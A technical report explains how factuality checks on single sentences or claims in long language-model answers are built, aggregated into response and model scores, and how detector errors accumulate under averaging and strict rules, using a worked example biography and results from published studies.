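# Combining sentence-level and paragraph-level factuality checks for long outputs

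## What does it mean to check a long answer piece by piece?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write answers that run from a paragraph to many pages. Often most of the statements in such an answer are right and a few are wrong. The usual way to check the answer is to split it into small pieces, judge each piece, and combine the verdicts into one judgement of the whole. It is an open question whether that combined judgement is accurate, even when most of the verdicts are.

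In this report, a *response* is the whole text a model produces for one prompt. A *unit* is a piece of the response that a checker judges on its own. It is either a sentence or a *claim*, a short statement carrying one piece of information. A *detector* is any method that scores the truth of a unit or response.

Take a short biography of an invented botanist:

> Ines Halvorsen was a botanist. She was born in 1884. She studied in Copenhagen. She published her first book in 1921. The book described the mosses of western Norway. She died as director of the botanical garden in Bergen.

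Suppose the book really came out in 1912 and the other five statements are true. A single verdict of "true" or "false" on the whole response is not much use, because "true" overlooks the wrong date and "false" rates this biography the same as one that makes Halvorsen a Danish composer. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of two model-written biographies of the actress Bridget Moynahan. A reference source supported 66.7% of the claims in one and 10% of the claims in the other, yet both score zero under a rule that requires every claim to be supported.

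Even a single sentence can mix supported and unsupported information. In the ChatGPT biographies that Min and colleagues studied, 40% of sentences did, and the average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information. A single verdict on the whole answer also doesn't show where the errors are, which is why Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, argue that a checker of long text has to point to the specific segments that are wrong.

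An editor deciding whether to print the Halvorsen biography has six verdicts, five passes and one fail, and still needs a rule for turning them into a decision. The choice of rule can change which model looks more accurate. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured both the share of false statements within each response and the share of responses with at least one false statement. On biomedical questions, the small open model Alpaca 7B got 24.4% of its statements wrong, against 20.4% for Llama 2-Chat 7B. But only 53.5% of Alpaca's responses contained a false statement, against 58.7% of Llama's. The paper attributes such mismatches to some models writing shorter responses with fewer facts, which leaves fewer chances for error.

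The same thing happens with later models. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), shows that o3 had a slightly lower share of wrong claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%) but a higher share of responses with at least one major wrong claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The newer gpt-5-thinking had lower rates than both models, with 4.5% of claims wrong and 4.8% of responses containing a major wrong claim.

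### Decomposition, unit scoring, aggregation

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) divides checking a long answer piece by piece into three steps, and most methods fit this scheme.

*Decomposition* splits the response into units. A simple program can split a text into sentences, but extracting claims usually takes a language model. The choice of unit matters for longer sentences because they can contain several claims. For example, "Halvorsen, a botanist who studied in Copenhagen, published her first book in 1921" counts as one false sentence, or as two true claims and one false one. Claims can also lose their context when they are separated. Nobody can check "The book described the mosses of western Norway" without knowing which book it means, so SAFE, a checker from 2024, rewrites vague references before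 checking. Researchers disagree about how much splitting helps.

*Unit scoring* applies a detector to each unit. The detector typically outputs a number between 0 and 1, where higher means more likely correct, and a threshold turns this number into a verdict.

*Aggregation* combines the unit scores into a single score for the whole response. The two simplest methods are the averaging rule, which takes the mean of the unit scores, and the strict rule, which passes a response only if every unit passes.

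Detectors come in four main kinds, and three of them go back to work that also shaped the pipeline.

**Comparison with a source.** One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second. For example, "I saw a red cat" entails "I saw a cat" (O'Connor, 2025, *Factuality*, lecture slides). Researchers train small models to recognise this relation, but early attempts to check summaries with them worked poorly. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, attributed this to the models being trained on pairs of sentences but used on whole documents. In one of their examples, an entailment model gave a three-sentence summary a 0.91 probability of following from its document, although the last sentence had no support. When they compared sentence with sentence, the unsupported sentence scored at most 0.04 against anything in the document. This kind of detector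 measures faithfulness, meaning agreement with a given source, rather than factuality, meaning agreement with the world. A summary therefore fails the check if it adds a true fact that is missing from the document.

One way to check a long answer is to search for evidence on each claim. For FActScore, Min and colleagues had people check biographies claim by claim against Wikipedia, at about $4 per biography, then automated the job by retrieving passages and having a language model judge each claim. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023; O'Connor notes that scores are much higher now. SAFE sends queries to a web search engine for each claim. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes a faster successor, VeriFastScore, in which one trained model, once it has the evidence, extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly a single pass. Most research on long-form factuality uses some version of this method, according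 to *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026). But Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, found that the common scores give credit for supported claims that have nothing to do with the prompt, so a model can raise its score by adding true but irrelevant claims. Filtering those claims out cut measured precision by 4 to 15 percentage points.

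**Agreement among repeated samples.** *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the model the same prompt 20 more times and compares each sentence of the original response with the new responses. If the model is asked about Halvorsen again, the botany should appear every time, while an invented publication date may change from 1921 to 1918 to 1925. The method uses no outside evidence, so it can't catch a mistake that the model repeats in every sample.

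Obeso and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to flag fabricated names, dates and citations as the model writes them. The check adds almost no delay because it needs no search or resampling, but it does require access to the model's internals.

### How to tell whether a detector is any good

Suppose a detector gives the Halvorsen biography these scores:

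| Statement | In fact | Score |
|---|---|---|
| She was a botanist | true | 0.95 |
| Born in 1884 | true | 0.80 |
| Studied in Copenhagen | true | 0.30 |
| First book in 1921 | false | 0.40 |
| The book was about mosses | true | 0.70 |
| Died as director of the garden | true | 0.85 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags Copenhagen and the date. Its *detection rate*, the share of false units that it flags, is one out of one. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of true units that it flags, is one out of five. If the threshold is lowered to 0.35, the detector flags only Copenhagen, so the detection rate drops to zero and the false-alarm rate stays at one out of five.

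Six statements are too few to estimate error rates from. To get more realistic rates, Obeso and colleagues planted errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages and ran the search-based labeller that had produced the training data for their probes. It caught 729 of 904 planted errors (80.6%) and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the names, dates and other details they had left unchanged. A hundred biographies like Halvorsen's would contain 100 false dates and 500 true statements. At those rates, the labeller would flag about 81 of the false dates and about 79 of the true statements, so roughly half of its flags would be wrong.

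*AUROC* does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the table, four of the five true statements score above the false date, so the AUROC is 0.8. On long responses from the model Llama-3.3-70B, the best probes of Obeso and colleagues reached 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method based on repeated samples.

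AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the table would leave it at 0.8. *Calibration* measures whether the scores match how often statements are true. Of the statements scored 0.8, eight in ten should be true. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Bouchard and colleagues concluded that their better scorers were effective for ranking and filtering claims but too poorly calibrated for their scores to be used as probabilities.

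For whole responses, researchers often report a *correlation*. They give each response a combined score, have people or a stronger checker work out its actual accuracy, and measure how closely the two rise and fall together, where 1 means perfectly and 0 means not at all. Manakul and colleagues averaged their sentence scores over 238 passages written by GPT-3 and got a correlation of 0.78 with human labels. This result should be read with some caution because the passages ranged from decent to wholly invented, and items that lie far apart are easier to rank. If a hundred biographies each had exactly one false date in six, their accuracy would not vary, so there would be no correlation to measure. Correlation also does not detect a constant error, so a checker that scores every response 20 points too low can still correlate perfectly with actual accuracy.

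### Four questions about the whole

So far, "accurate" has had more than one meaning. People may want a judgement of a whole response for quite different purposes, and combining unit verdicts can preserve accuracy for one purpose but not for another.

**What share of it is true?** This share is the response's *factual precision*. For the Halvorsen response, it is five sixths, or 83%. Here, preserving accuracy means that the estimated share is close to the real one, which can happen even when the detector's individual verdicts are wrong. At the threshold of 0.35, the detector wrongly flags Copenhagen and wrongly passes the date, but the two errors cancel out and it reports exactly five sixths.

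Min and colleagues found the same effect with real systems. ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than a smaller model paired with a second test. But most of ChatGPT's mistakes were passing unsupported claims, and its estimates for two sets of biographies were off by 5.1 and 6.8 points. The smaller combination, whose mistakes were more balanced, was off by only 1.4 and 0.4. The result reversed on biographies from a third system, PerplexityAI, where the smaller combination was off by 9.9 points and ChatGPT by 0.8, so this is limited evidence for the effect.

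**Is anything in it false?** A reader of medical or legal text may care about little else, because one invented dosage or court case can cause harm. The checker now has to pass responses with no errors and fail the rest, and its mistakes no longer usefully cancel out. If Halvorsen's date were corrected to 1912, the biography would be flawless, but the false alarm about Copenhagen would be enough to fail it.

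A confidence score for a long answer needs a definition of what it measures. A score of 0.8 for the biography could be the chance that all six statements are true, or it could be the share of statements expected to be true. Those are very different assurances, and a bare "confidence score" doesn't show which one is meant. Once the event is defined, the score must be calibrated at the level of the whole response to be accurate. If 0.8 is the chance that nothing is false, then eight in ten responses with that score should contain no false statement.

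**Does the whole leave a false impression?** Suppose the date is corrected, so all six statements are true, but the answer omits that Halvorsen had been director of the garden for only three weeks when she died. Most readers will think she ran it for years. *JANUS* (2026), a study of distortion in model-written text, draws on older research into *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a misleading impression.

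Omissions can also mislead, whether or not they are intentional. Min and colleagues show a biography of Mary I of England that scores high on factual precision but describes how she lost her place in the line of succession without explaining how she got it back. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026), a study of news previews, found that adding the missing background or condition was often enough to correct a misleading omission.

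For this last question, preserving accuracy would mean giving a misleading response a low score even when each of its units is correct. Better detectors won't achieve this, because even a perfect one would give full marks to each of the six statements in Halvorsen's biography, and the biography would then get full marks under both the averaging rule and the strict rule. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* attributes the problem to the format, because a flat list of independent yes-or-no checks can't account for how the facts are ordered and grouped or what the answer should have covered.

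## How are the verdicts on single statements combined into one score?

Suppose a better detector checks the Halvorsen biography. It gives 0.95 to the statement that she was a botanist, 0.90 each to her birth year and her studies in Copenhagen, 0.85 to the subject of the book, 0.80 to the directorship and 0.20 to the false publication date. A threshold of 0.5 now separates the true statements from the false one, but the score for the whole biography can still be anything from 0.10 to 0.83, depending on the aggregation rule.

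In the table, s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n units. The last column shows each rule's result for a longer biography with 24 more statements, all scored 0.90.

| Rule | Formula | 6 statements | 30 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Share passed | number of scores above 0.5, divided by n | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Strict | the lowest of s₁, …, sₙ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
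| Product | s₁ × … × sₙ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Rank-weighted mean | mean of the sorted scores, with weight n for the lowest down to 1 for the highest | 0.67 | 0.85 |

Min and colleagues' FActScore averages yes-or-no verdicts, so the mean is the factual precision. With graded scores, the mean (0.77) reflects the detector's uncertainty about the five true statements, while the share of statements that pass (0.83) does not. If the scores are calibrated, the mean is the expected share of true statements. This holds even when errors tend to cluster, because expected values add up whether or not the statements are independent.

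The product also has a meaning, but it needs a stronger assumption. If the scores are calibrated and the statements are independent, the product is the chance that every statement is true. Statements in a biography are rarely independent. For example, if Halvorsen never wrote a book, the date and the subject of the book are both wrong. Without independence, these six scores only place the chance of a flawless biography between 0 and 0.20. The upper limit is the strict rule's score, since a whole text can't be more likely to be true than its least likely statement.

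The product also shrinks as statements are added. In the longer biography it falls to 0.01, even though every added statement is good. The geometric mean corrects for length by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of statements. It is still more sensitive to low scores than the ordinary mean, so the six-statement biography has an ordinary mean of 0.77 but a geometric mean of 0.69. A rank-weighted mean lets its designer choose how much low scores matter. It equals the ordinary mean when all weights are equal and the strict rule when all the weight is on the lowest score.

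For long answers, the last column matters most. The false date is still there, but the mean has risen by ten points and the geometric mean by sixteen because the good statements dilute the error. Only the strict rule and the product don't improve. But Bouchard and colleagues found that averaging tracked the accuracy of whole responses best overall and the strict rule worst, though their measure of accuracy was itself an average.

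### What to do with an unclear verdict

A checker often finds nothing that settles a claim either way, and the score given to such claims can matter more than the rule for combining scores. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) had people compare 320 claims from model responses with web search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted only 2.8%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. Song and colleagues count contradicted and inconclusive claims alike as failures, which gives this set a factual precision of 55%.

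*DisasterVLG* (Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for testing descriptions of disaster photographs, defines a strict and a lenient version of precision. Strict precision is m / n, where m is the number of claims that match a reference description and n is the total number of claims. Lenient precision is m / (m + x), where x is the number of claims that contradict the reference, so it ignores claims that the reference doesn't mention. The lenient formula would give 95% for the 320 claims above.

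Neither number is obviously wrong. The 55% comes from counting obscure truths as errors, just like inventions, and the 95% comes from not penalizing a model for statements nobody can look up. Factual precision scores from two papers may therefore not be comparable, even when both papers average their verdicts. Li and colleagues, for example, let their checker answer true, false or unknown and count only "false" as an error, so their error rates should be lower than those of a FActScore-style check on the same text.

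### Giving some claims more weight

FActScore treats every claim as equally important, so in practice the program that splits the text determines how much each piece of information counts. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split a single description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best of these, and that it is one of the best in the world. An average counts roughly the same information four times.

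*AGSC* (2026), a method for estimating how uncertain a long text is, sorts the units into themes, averages the uncertainty within each theme, and weights each theme by its share of the response. The resulting score can equal the ordinary mean of all the units. Suppose four of Halvorsen's six statements are about her life and two are about her book. The average for her life gets a weight of 4/6 and the average for the book gets 2/6, which gives the mean of all six. The same happens when units belong partly to several themes, as long as each unit's memberships add up to one. The score can differ from the mean only if a theme's weight is not proportional to its size.

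Harm is one candidate for such a weight. An invented drug dose can kill an animal, while the wrong year for a cited study usually does no damage. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, have a language model rate every claim in a veterinary answer from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). The rating is for the harm that would follow if the claim were wrong and a vet acted on it, so it doesn't depend on whether the claim is actually right. Separately, the model decides whether the excerpts cited in the answer support the claim. With w for the harm rating, the score is

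score = 1 − (sum of w^p over the unsupported claims) / (sum of w^p over all claims)

The exponent p is 2.426, so that level 5 carries half of the total weight if all five levels are equally common. The weight of level 5 is 5^2.426, or about 49.6, and the weights of levels 1 to 4 (1, 5.4, 14.4 and 28.9) add up to the same amount.

Suppose a veterinary answer has one claim at level 5, the dose, and five claims at level 2. The score is 0.35 if only the dose is unsupported and 0.93 if only one of the level 2 claims is unsupported. An unweighted average would be 0.83 in both cases.

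Kartáč and colleagues also report an absolute score, which is the numerator of the fraction. It measures total unsupported harm, so it has no upper limit and tends to grow with the length of the passage. To test both versions, they had veterinary students and practitioners label 4,068 claims from 1,022 passages. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, harm ratings raised the absolute score's rank correlation with the experts to 0.75, from 0.68 when the model only checked support. They made no real difference for the score between 0 and 1 (0.78 with harm ratings, 0.79 without).

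That second result is less surprising given that passages averaged about four claims. Harm weights can change a passage's score only if it contains both supported and unsupported claims. Otherwise the weights cancel, and the score is 1 if all the claims are supported or 0 if none are.

A bigger limitation is that the experts never rated a whole passage. Kartáč and colleagues put the experts' ratings of single claims into the same formula and compared the result with the model's. The correlations therefore show how well a model can replace an expert in rating claims, but not whether a vet would agree with the formula's score for the passage. The experts also agreed only moderately about harm (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The exact exponent seems to matter little, since values between 1 and 3 gave similar correlations.

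The harm ratings can also narrow the strict rule so that a passage fails only if it has at least one unsupported claim rated 4 or 5. The strongest judges caught at least 80% of the passages that failed this test according to the experts, though their precision was somewhat lower. Without the harm ratings, a considerably larger share of the flagged passages were false alarms.

### Learning the rule from data

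The weights can be learned instead of set by hand. SummaC, the 2021 summary checker by Laban and colleagues, has a hand-made version and a learned one. Both start by running an entailment model on each document sentence paired with each summary sentence.

The hand-made version takes the highest score for each summary sentence and averages them. In the example with the unsupported last sentence, the three highest scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, so the summary gets 0.67. Deleting the last sentence would raise this to 0.985. The method's weakness is that it relies on a single highest score for each sentence, so one spurious match in a long document is enough to make an unsupported sentence look supported.

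The learned version uses all the scores. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 50 equal bands and counts how many document sentences fall into each. With five bands instead of 50, a summary sentence with the scores 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 would become the list 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. The sentence's score is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by a learned weight for its band. Because there are so few weights, 10,000 artificial training examples were enough. On six datasets of summaries, this version reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries) of 74.4%, 5 points better than earlier methods.

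However, the program learns only how to judge one sentence against many pieces of evidence. The summary's score is still the plain mean of its sentence scores, so a twenty-sentence summary with one sentence at 0.04 and the rest at 0.98 would get 0.93.

### A geometric mean with a cut-off

A more recent rule tries to combine a graded score with a strict one. It belongs to HallDetect, a system that checks a response against a source document and runs on a single consumer graphics card. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe it as follows. A small language model extracts the claims. An entailment model then compares each claim with pieces of the document, from the whole text down to about a sixteenth of it. The claim's score is the highest probability of entailment in any piece minus the highest probability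 of contradiction in any piece, so it lies between −1 and 1. With c₁ to cₙ for the claim scores, the score of the response is

FED = 1 − (c₁ × … × cₙ)^(1/n) if all claim scores are above 0, and FED = 1 otherwise

FED stands for "factuality entailment decomposition". A high value is bad, and the system flags a response at 0.5 or above.

Their worked example uses made-up probabilities and a news story about a city's transit plan. The response contains three claims. The first, that the council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line, gets 0.93 − 0.04 = 0.89. The second is that the mayor opposes the plan, which she praises in the story. It gets 0.18 − 0.86 = −0.68. The third is that the new stations will have underground parking, which the story never mentions. It gets 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15. Two scores are below zero, so FED is 1 and the system flags the response.

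The cut-off is broader than the penalty for a confident contradiction that Oukelmoun and colleagues describe. The parking claim had a contradiction probability of only 0.21, but this was higher than its entailment probability, which alone would have been enough to fail the response.

The geometric mean matters mainly when several claims are weak at once. If the six Halvorsen scores were claim scores, FED would be 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, and the biography would pass with its false date. The date's score would have to fall from 0.20 to below 0.03 before FED reached 0.5. In a response with ten claims, nine at 0.90, the tenth would have to fall below 0.0025. So when a response has one bad claim among many good ones, it is nearly always the cut-off that catches it.

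The results look like those of a strict rule. Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect on four datasets, with three models extracting the claims. On summaries of news articles, it caught between 96% and 100% of the unfaithful ones, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were unfaithful. The same entailment model, applied to the whole article and the whole summary at once, caught 52%, and 83% of its flags were right. On summaries of dialogues, the best version of HallDetect caught 94% of the unfaithful ones, but more than three quarters of its flags were false alarms. Overall, HallDetect did better than the comparison methods on three datasets. On the fourth, a set of biomedical questions, simpler methods sometimes matched or beat it.

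None of this tests the aggregation rule, because no experiment changes only how the scores are combined. HallDetect also splits the response and cuts up the document, which the whole-text check does not do. Taking the minimum of the same claim scores might have worked just as well. The comparison also uses a single threshold. Oukelmoun and colleagues acknowledge that, when unfaithful responses are common, this can overstate the performance of a system that flags nearly everything.

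The system also extracts at most ten claims per response, so most statements in a report of several pages are left out of the score, whatever formula is used.

### Short answers and F1@K

A response can get high factual precision by saying very little. If the Halvorsen biography consisted only of "She was a botanist", its precision would be 100%. Adding a claim raises the expected precision only if the claim is more likely to be supported than the response's average claim. A model optimized only for precision should therefore state just the claim most likely to be supported. *FACTALIGN* (Huang and Chen, 2024) also points out this loophole. The strict rule and the product are worse in this respect, because an extra claim can never raise the score.

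Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims in biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. A careful reader may prefer the filtered biographies, but filtering didn't improve the model's knowledge, and a score based on precision alone doesn't account for the information removed.

Refusing to answer helps as well. FActScore leaves out prompts that a model declines, and ChatGPT declined 14.2% of them in 2023. If each refusal had counted as zero, its score would have been 50% instead of 58%. (What to do with responses that contain no claims at all is a related problem.)

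SAFE's answer to this, introduced together with its question set LongFact in 2024, was to add a measure of quantity. Let S be the number of supported claims, n the number of all claims, and K the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. Then

precision P = S / n

recall R = S / K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the smaller of the two, so a response scores well only if both are high. The Halvorsen biography has five supported claims out of six. With K = 10, its precision is 0.83, its recall is 0.50 and its F1@K is 0.625. The one-sentence version has perfect precision but a recall of 0.10, so its F1@K is only 0.18.

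As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S / (n + K)

For the biography this is 10/16, again 0.625. In this simpler form, each new claim adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction, and 2 to the top if it is supported. The expected score therefore rises whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score, which here means above 31%. Training a model on this score would reward it for including some statements that are probably false, until it has K supported ones. After that, recall can't rise, and an extra claim only helps if it is more reliable than the average of those already there.

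So F1@K replaces a bias towards short answers with a bias towards long ones, and a larger K makes the new bias stronger. The same biography scores 0.91 with K = 5, 0.31 with K = 26 and 0.09 with K = 100.

In VeriScore, Song and colleagues set K separately for each kind of task, as the median number of claims in the responses of all the models they compare. K was 26 for biographies, 32 for LongFact and 11 for a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. This method is practical, but about half of the responses contain fewer than K claims by construction, so they can't reach full recall even if they contain no errors. A model's score also depends on which other models are compared, because adding a few wordy ones raises K for all of them.

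Song and colleagues' own results illustrate the length bias. The newer of two versions of GPT-3.5 wrote about 9 sentences per response and scored 43.5, while the older one wrote about 16 and scored 56.0. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to length. They call it debatable whether longer answers are always better, especially since Min and colleagues had found that later claims in a response tend to be less accurate.

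The definition also varies between papers that use the same name. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main measure, describes K as the median number of *supported* claims, a lower threshold that about half of the responses reach. Huang and Chen's recall formula counts all claims, supported or not, which would give the Halvorsen biography 0.70 instead of 0.625.

This last difference matters because Huang and Chen use the score for training, where they treat a response as a good example if its F1@100 is above 0.75. Taken as written, their formula rejects a response with 60 claims, all supported, and accepts one with 100 claims, 39 of them unsupported. They apply a stricter rule to single sentences, which count as good examples only if all of their claims are supported.

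"Recall" normally means the share of the relevant facts that an answer covers, but under all of these definitions, any K supported claims are enough for full recall, important or not. Measuring coverage requires a list of what the answer should contain. Diba and colleagues have such a list because each of their photographs comes with a reference description. They define recall as the share of the reference facts that a response mentions, counting each fact once. For most open questions, nobody has written such a list.

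### From responses to models

Comparing models requires combining the results from many responses into one number. One way is to compute the factual precision of each response and average the results, so that each response counts equally. Another is to pool the claims from all responses and compute the share that is supported, so that each claim counts equally.

Suppose two models each write a short biography with 6 claims and a long one with 30:

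| | Short biography | Long biography | Average per response | Pooled claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 6 supported | 15 of 30 supported | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Model B | 3 of 6 supported | 24 of 30 supported | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Model A is slightly better when scores are averaged per response, but Model B is much better when all claims are pooled. The per-response average estimates how accurate the next answer will be, which is what someone with a single question wants to know. The pooled figure is the chance that a claim picked at random from everything the model wrote is supported. Diba and colleagues report both kinds of figure and note that the pooled one depends mostly on the long responses.

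Papers aren't always clear about whether a score is averaged over responses or pooled across all facts. Min and colleagues define a model's FActScore as an average over responses. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, describes it as the number of supported facts divided by the total number of generated facts, which is the pooled figure.

The same choice comes up within a single response when a checker works with both sentences and claims. If one sentence contains a single false claim and the next contains five true ones, averaging the two sentence scores gives 0.50, while averaging the six claims gives 0.83.

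HaluEval 2.0, Li and colleagues' benchmark, reports a "micro" and a "macro" hallucination rate. The micro rate (false statements per response) follows the averaging rule, and the macro rate (responses with any false statement) follows the strict rule. These are the two rates on which Alpaca and Llama 2-Chat swapped places. The names can be confusing because a micro-average usually pools items, but neither rate here pools claims.

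Reporting both rates shows how errors are distributed across responses. Responses without a false statement add nothing to the micro rate, so dividing it by the macro rate gives the average share of false statements in responses that have at least one. On the benchmark's open-domain questions, two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, had nearly the same micro rate (25.9% and 25.3%) but very different macro rates (44.5% and 70.5%). In responses with an error, an average of 58% of statements were false for text-davinci-002 and 36% for text-davinci-003. The averaging rule gives the two models nearly the same score, although text-davinci-002 concentrated its errors in fewer responses.

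## How do a checker's mistakes add up over a long answer?

Suppose a detector catches 70% of false units (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 5% of true ones (its false-alarm rate). Whether that is good enough for long responses depends mostly on the aggregation rule. The mistakes shift the score under the averaging rule by an amount that doesn't grow with length, but false alarms accumulate under the strict rule. By 100 units, a detector using the strict rule fails almost every response, even flawless ones.

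### Under the averaging rule

Suppose 90% of the units in a response are true. The detector passes 95% of the true units and 30% of the false ones, so the share that passes is, on average,

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.885

The number of units doesn't affect this calculation, so a paragraph and a fifty-page report would both score 1.5 points too low if both were 90% true.

More generally, let p be the share of units that are true, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Then

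expected score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)

False alarms lower the score by p × f, and missed errors raise it by (1 − p)(1 − d). The two cancel when these amounts are equal, which for this detector happens when about 86% of the units are true. Better responses score too low and worse ones too high:

| Units that are true | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.885 |
| 86% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.625 |
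| 20% | 0.43 |

The detector compresses the range from 0 to 1 into a range from 0.30 to 0.95, so a real 10-point difference between two models shows up as 6.5 points. The better model still ranks higher, provided the detector has the same error rates on both.

This may be why the smaller checker's mistakes in Min and colleagues' 2023 paper nearly cancelled out on two sets of biographies but not on the set PerplexityAI wrote. Errors that balance at one level of text accuracy don't balance at another, and the checker's error rates may also differ from one model's text to the next.

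A checker's error rate alone doesn't show how far off its average score is, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three people judged 786 claims from biographies and could search the whole internet. FActScore's verdicts matched the majority on only 70% of the claims. Disagreement on the other 30% could leave the average exactly right or put it 30 points off, depending on the direction of the mistakes. These mistakes probably don't cancel, because Zhao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to FActScore's reliance on a single Wikipedia page, which makes it reject true claims that the page doesn't mention. For example, it rejected the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate* because it checked the page of an actor, Lanny Flaherty, instead of the film's.

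### Noise and correction

As a response gets longer, the bias stays the same but the noise shrinks. For a response that is 90% true, the standard deviation of the score (roughly, its typical distance from 0.885) is 0.25 divided by the square root of the number of units. This gives 5.6 points for 20 units, 2.5 points for 100, and 0.8 points for 1,000 units pooled from many responses. The bias of 1.5 points is therefore small compared with the noise in a single short response, but it can be the larger source of error when comparing models on thousands of claims.

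Anyone who knows the detector's two error rates can remove the bias by solving the formula for p:

p = (score − (1 − d)) / (d − f)

For the example, this gives (0.885 − 0.30) / 0.65 = 0.90. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The correction also magnifies the noise because it divides by 0.65. With 20 units, the standard deviation rises from 5.6 to 8.7 points, and a response in which every unit passes gets an estimate of 108%. The formula therefore works much better for averages over many responses than for a single one.

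The correction also needs the right error rates for the text being checked. If the false-alarm rate is really 0.10, the example's corrected score is 0.83, seven points too low. If the detection rate is really 0.60, the corrected score is 0.915, only 1.5 points too high. The false-alarm rate matters more because nine tenths of the units are true. A checker tested on famous people and then used on obscure ones could easily have a higher false-alarm rate, because evidence for true claims is harder to find.

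This sensitivity is a serious problem for recent models. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, another chart in the GPT-5 card, shows that 1% or less of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong on three public sets of prompts. If the example detector checked a model whose claims are right 99% of the time, it would flag about 5.7% of them, and only one flag in eight would be correct. If the model then halved its error rate, its average score would rise by only 0.3 points.

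OpenAI's grader must wrongly flag far fewer than 5% of true claims, because it flags only 1% of all claims. But false alarms could still make up a large part of that 1%. For a different evaluation in the same card, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, OpenAI also had people judge the claims, and they agreed with the grader 75% of the time. Staff who reviewed the disagreements found that the grader tended to catch real errors the people had missed. This is reassuring, but the correction requires both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which a single agreement figure doesn't provide.

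### Under the strict rule

A flawless response passes the strict rule only if the detector raises no false alarm on any of its units. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of this is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each unit. The chance that the detector flags the response is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n for a flawless response of n units

1 − (1 − f)^(n − k) × (1 − d)^k for a response with k false units

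For the example detector, this gives:

| Units | Flawless responses flagged | Responses with one false unit flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 6 | 26% | 77% |
| 25 | 72% | 91% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 99.8% |

The detector finds the false unit only 70% of the time, however long the response is. The share of flawed responses it flags, in the last column, rises with length because longer responses contain more true statements that it can flag by mistake. With 25 units, that share is 91%, but 21 of those points come from responses in which the detector misses the real error and flags a true statement instead. An editor who looked up only the flagged statements would find them true and approve those responses for print.

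A flag on a response of 25 units is only weak evidence of an error. Suppose half of such responses are flawless and half have one false unit. Of the flagged responses, 56% are flawed, up from 50% before the check. A pass is more informative, since 76% of the responses that pass are flawless. With 100 units, a pass would be just as informative, but only about 4 responses in 1,000 would pass.

The detector could instead use a stricter threshold for flagging. To flag at most 5% of flawless responses, it needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.2% per unit for responses with 25 units, or 0.05% for those with 100. These rates keep the total within 5% even if false alarms aren't independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the chances for each unit.

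Such a low rate costs a lot of detection. How much depends on how far apart the scores of true and false units are. If each group follows a bell curve of the same width, the example detector has an AUROC of about 0.94. Lowering its false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.2% then lowers its detection rate from 70% to about 24%. It would flag 28% of the 25-unit responses with one false unit, against 5% of the flawless ones. (Setting such a threshold so that it comes with a statistical guarantee is a separate problem.)

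Another option is to keep the same threshold and fail a response only if it has four or more flags. For responses with 25 units, this cuts false alarms to about 3%, but it catches only 9% of responses with one false unit. A single error produces at most one flag, so the response fails only if at least three correct units are also flagged. For finding isolated errors, a stricter threshold for flagging each unit works better than tolerating a few flags.

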